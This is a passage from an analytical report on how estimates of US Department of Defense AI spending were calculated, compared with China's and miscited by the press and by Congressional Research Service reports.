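Stanford's own count is less than half as large as the commercial ones, probably because of the search rules. Bloomberg Government combined federal product codes with more than 100 AI keywords and counted the full value of each transaction whose title or description matched. The largest DoD contract it found in 2021 was a $70 million award for vehicle prototypes, which covered autonomous vehicles but also lighter vehicles, car cybersecurity and energy storage. Stanford HAI warned that contractors may also add keywords to their applications, which would add projects with little AI to the count.

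Changes in one firm's counts can be as hard to interpret as differences between firms. Deltek first counted $7.7 billion for FY2020 to FY2022, then $5.6 billion for FY2022 to FY2024, with growth of 6 percent over those later three years. Deltek probably changed what it counts. Under a single method, both figures could be right only if AI contract spending fell by well over a third in FY2022, and Govini's series rose by a fifth that year.

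The budget counts also differ because Bloomberg Government included the full budget of each program that matched its AI keywords. Its search of DoD's FY2022 research request produced a total of $10.0 billion, more than eleven times DoD's own figure of $874 million. That total is closer to the size of the programs that AI might affect than to the cost of the AI. For a cyber-defense project that uses AI, for instance, it includes staff, hardware and running costs, although the AI software may be a small part. One of the five largest programs on Bloomberg Government's FY2021 list was a $254 million effort to counter weapons of mass destruction.

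DoD's figure, by contrast, includes only unclassified research, development and testing that DoD considers specific to AI, so it misses AI inside larger projects and any finished AI systems the military buys. By this measure, DoD requested $0.93 billion for FY2020, $0.84 billion for FY2021, $0.87 billion for FY2022, $1.1 billion for FY2023 and $1.8 billion for FY2024. The requests are useful for following DoD's stated priorities, provided its definition stays the same, but they don't show what DoD spent.

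The $90.7 billion figure is about 150 times Stanford's estimate of what DoD obligated in 2024. The two-year difference in dates can't explain much of the gap. The larger figure measures potential value rather than obligations, and one large purchasing agreement can add billions to such a count before anyone orders anything. DoD's shared cloud contract with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, is worth up to $9 billion. The 1,319 DoD contracts in the analysis have an average potential value of $69 million. In Stanford's data, the average federal AI contract has $1.2 million in obligations, and half have $150,000 or less.

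Potential value also exaggerates growth and DoD's share of the market. IBM reports that DoD's total rose by 1,605 percent from 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $5.3 billion. A few large agreements could produce a jump like that without a similar rise in spending. DoD had 76 percent of the AI contracts in the 2026 analysis but 98.9 percent of their potential value. In 2024, it had 74 percent of obligations on contracts and other transactions.

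## How the figures travelled through the press, the military and Congress

Most writers who used Govini's 2017 figures copied them correctly. The bigger errors came when people compared the figures with numbers that measured something else, or treated one part of the AI spending as the total.

### Press coverage

The Washington Post covered the report on 3 December 2017. Davenport (2017) wrote in *Future wars may depend as much on algorithms as on ammunition* that investment in AI, big data and cloud computing had risen from $5.6 billion to $7.4 billion in five years, and linked the increase to a technological arms race with China. In the trade press coverage that followed, Corrin gave the total and AI's 33 percent share. Nextgov, in a story from the trade magazine FCW, gave the combined total but no amount for AI. MeriTalk gave the 33 percent share and added that big data was the largest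 part and had been fairly flat. None of these writers presented the $7.4 billion as AI spending alone.

Work had asked readers to remember that the data covered only unclassified contracts, but the trade stories from Corrin, Nextgov and MeriTalk didn't mention this limit. The omission matters most in a story about whether DoD spends enough, because excluding classified contracts makes total spending look smaller than it is. Of the three, only MeriTalk told readers that Work was an adviser to Govini's board.

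As with computer vision, Corrin understated the growth of the three AI segments by reporting yearly rates as if they covered all five years. Over the full period, Learning and Intelligence grew by about 90 percent, Advanced Computing by 73 percent and AI Systems by 114 percent. Nextgov overstated growth by reporting that spending had jumped in all three categories (AI, big data and cloud), although big data spending rose by less than 4 percent in five years.

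Writers used the same $7.4 billion total to show that spending was rising fast and to suggest that it was too low. Nextgov treated it as a boost, with most of the increase coming from AI. Corrin's headline gave the figure, followed by the question "Is that enough?" MeriTalk used Work's phrase to ask whether DoD or Congress was "putting enough of its money where its mouth is", and noted that AI was only a third of the total.

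Govini's contract totals support the reading that DoD's spending rose, but not that it was too low, though both could be true. To show that DoD was spending too little, a writer would need to know what its plans would cost or what its rivals were spending on the same things. AI's share of the total is an especially poor test because it depends on what else Govini chose to count. If Govini had left out big data, AI's share would have been 63 percent with no change in DoD's spending.

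The figures were also used to sell cloud services. GovLoop's *Supporting Today's Warfighter With Machine Learning and the Cloud*, a report made with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, lists the $7.4 billion total, its 32.4 percent growth and the correct split among the three categories. Beside them is Amazon's own figure of more than 60 percent savings for defense agencies that used the cloud for public websites. The rest of the report argues that military AI needs a strong cloud service behind it, and the closing pages promote Amazon's. Only $1.4 billion of the total was cloud spending, so the total is about five times the size of the market Amazon was selling to. The growth figure understates that market's growth, since cloud spending rose by 53 percent.

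### The comparison with China

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, told an Air Force Association breakfast that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on AI systems in 2017. She expected the figure to reach at least $70 billion by 2020. In *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*, Pawlyk (2018) quoted Jamieson's call to compare American spending with China's, then gave Govini's figure of $7.4 billion for FY2017. Pawlyk seems to have added Govini's figure, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same estimates from the speech without mentioning Govini's.

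Pawlyk explained that AI made up about 33 percent of the $7.4 billion, or about $2.4 billion. But the article also put the Pentagon's AI spending at "hundreds of millions". Depending on which of the three US figures they used, readers could conclude that China was spending less than twice as much, five times as much or more than ten times as much.

None of these ratios compares equivalent spending. Jamieson spoke of "total spending" in China, which could include companies as well as the government. Govini's $7.4 billion counted only unclassified contracts from one US department, but included big data and cloud as well as AI. It therefore covers too many technologies for this comparison and probably far too few spenders. According to the Congressional Research Service, US technology companies alone invested an estimated $20 billion to $30 billion in AI in 2016. If Jamieson's figure was for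 the whole Chinese economy, the United States was probably well ahead. If it was for the Chinese government, a fair American figure would include civilian agencies and DoD's own laboratories but leave out most big data and cloud spending.

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET brief, Acharya and Arnold (2019) point out that the method behind Jamieson's $70 billion estimate is not public. They also found that commentators often treated the figure as government research spending, which Jamieson had not said. A July 2019 column in The Hill, for example, compared it with the $4 billion DoD reportedly planned to spend on AI research in FY2020. MIT Technology Review reported that the figure had spread around Washington and added to fears that the United States was losing an AI arms race.

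Acharya and Arnold made their own estimate of the Chinese government's spending on AI research and development in 2018. They started with the finance ministry's accounts, which list $9.4 billion for basic research and $53.9 billion for applied research and development. They estimated AI's share of the basic research at 1 to 3 percent by searching the grants of China's largest funder of such work for AI terms and checking the result against the funder's own statistics. For applied work, they read 40 funding calls from a large national program. Of the 594 projects described, 22 were related to AI by a strict standard and 85 by a generous one, and Acharya and Arnold settled on a share of 3 to 10 percent.

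China doesn't publish its military research budget, so that part of the estimate is much rougher. The ministry's total for science and technology includes $44.8 billion that it doesn't assign to any purpose. Acharya and Arnold presumed that at least some of this was military, but thought it highly unlikely that all of it was. To see how high the spending could have been, they counted the full sum as military and assumed that about 60 percent of it went to research and development, and that 1 to 10 percent of that went to AI. Actual military spending on AI research could therefore have been much lower than the defense figures in the table.

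| Chinese government AI research and development, 2018 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $0.09 billion | $0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | $1.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Defense | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.0 billion** | **$8.4 billion** |

Acharya and Arnold have very low confidence in the exact totals and ask readers to treat them only as a rough order of magnitude. They are more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Under their generous assumptions, state-backed investment funds could have put another $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses. Even with that money, their high estimate is about $16 billion.

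This makes it unlikely that the Chinese government was spending many times as much on AI as the US government, though it doesn't refute Jamieson's $12 billion, which may include private spending. For military AI, the most comparable figures are $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for China and Govini's $2.4 billion for DoD, although the Chinese figure covers only research and development and Govini's also includes finished products. MIT Technology Review suggested that the United States could be outspending China on military AI, and later corrected its article to be more cautious about the Chinese military figures.

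CSET later used a method closer to Govini's and studied the Chinese military's contracts. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence*, the researchers looked at more than 18,300 public contracts and concluded that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the United States, or more. It is therefore still uncertain which military was spending more.

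### The $600 million baseline

The Congressional Research Service used a smaller number from Govini. In April 2018 it wrote that DoD's unclassified investment in AI "totaled just over $600 million" in FY2016. It cited page 9 of Govini's 2017 report for that figure and for a chart of DoD's AI spending from FY2012 to FY2017. But that page covers only Learning and Intelligence, one of the three segments in Govini's AI category.

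The $600 million is therefore almost certainly the amount for that one segment. This is an inference, because the text of page 9 gives no yearly totals and the Service probably read the number off a chart. But Govini's growth rates put the whole AI category at about $1.24 billion in FY2012, and it reached $2.44 billion in FY2017. If the category had totaled $600 million in FY2016, it would have halved in four years and then quadrupled in one.

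The Congressional Research Service added in January 2019 that the spending had risen to "over $800 million in FY2017", which fits the segment's $863 million. The FY2016 figure fits less closely. Constant growth would have put the segment at about $759 million that year, so its growth must have been uneven.

The error made DoD's effort look small. The Congressional Research Service gave the $600 million figure just after its estimate of $20 billion to $30 billion for US technology companies, and placed the chart in a discussion of whether Congress should provide more money for AI. The figure's definition of AI is hard to defend, even as a narrow one, because it includes modeling and simulation, much of which may not be AI, and leaves out computer vision. Project Maven, the Service's main example of military AI, uses computer vision to search drone footage.

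In the January 2019 edition, the Congressional Research Service used both of Govini's figures for FY2017. The main text gives "over $800 million", while a footnote citing page 7 of the same Govini report gives an estimated $2.4 billion for DoD's spending on AI in 2017. In the footnote, the Service compares the $2.4 billion with the value of Russia's entire AI industry. These figures also differ in scope, although the Service did explain what the Russian one measured.

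From November 2019, the Service used the $600 million as the first figure in a series showing growth in spending, and took the later figures from DoD's budget requests. *Emerging Military Technologies* (Sayler 2022), a second report for the Service, repeated the series, and the February 2024 update still included the $600 million.

| Edition | Later figure | Multiple of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
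| *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, November 2019 | $927 million for FY2020 | 1.5 |
| *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, November 2020 | $2.5 billion for FY2021, including autonomy | 4.2 |
| *Emerging Military Technologies*, November 2022 | $1.1 billion for FY2023 | 1.8 |
| *Emerging Military Technologies*, February 2024 | $1.8 billion for FY2024 | 3.0 |

Across these editions, DoD's AI investment appears to nearly triple in a year and then fall by more than half, mostly because the $2.5 billion figure includes autonomy. DoD requested $0.84 billion for AI alone in FY2021, slightly less than the year before, so autonomy probably accounts for about two thirds of the $2.5 billion.

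The starting figure matters just as much. If the series starts with Govini's whole AI category, spending rose from $2.44 billion in FY2017 to $2.5 billion in FY2021, an increase of less than 3 percent rather than fourfold.

Govini doesn't give an AI total for FY2016, but it would have been roughly $1.8 billion if AI Systems grew at a constant rate. That estimate combines about $986 million for AI Systems, $229 million for Advanced Computing and apparently about $600 million for Learning and Intelligence. The total would then have risen just under 40 percent by FY2021.

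These comparisons are unsound too, and they don't show that DoD's AI effort had stalled. Using Govini's whole AI category corrects the first error but still compares contract obligations with a budget request. The request also includes autonomous systems, which Govini had no category for. Sayler does say that the latest amount is a budget request and that actual investment may be higher. The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2019 that even a separate budget line for AI might give "a false precision", because it is hard to separate out spending on the technologies that AI relies on.

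Other writers repeated the $600 million baseline with fewer cautions. Acquisition Talk's *CRS report on artificial intelligence, China, and acquisition* (2019) compared it with a Bloomberg estimate of just over $4 billion for FY2020 and called the difference a sevenfold increase in four years. The increase would be about 50 percent with the figure that the Congressional Research Service used for FY2020. Acquisition Talk acknowledged that the numbers were hard to determine. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* repeated the growth from $600 million to a proposed $2.5 billion, but described it all as AI investment and did not mention autonomy.

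The baseline also became harder to trace. In November 2020 the Congressional Research Service still cited page 9 of Govini's report, along with DoD's budget overview. By November 2022, Sayler's footnote to the series cited DoD's budget overview and a Government Accountability Office report but not Govini, so readers had no sign that the $600 million came from a company's count of contracts.
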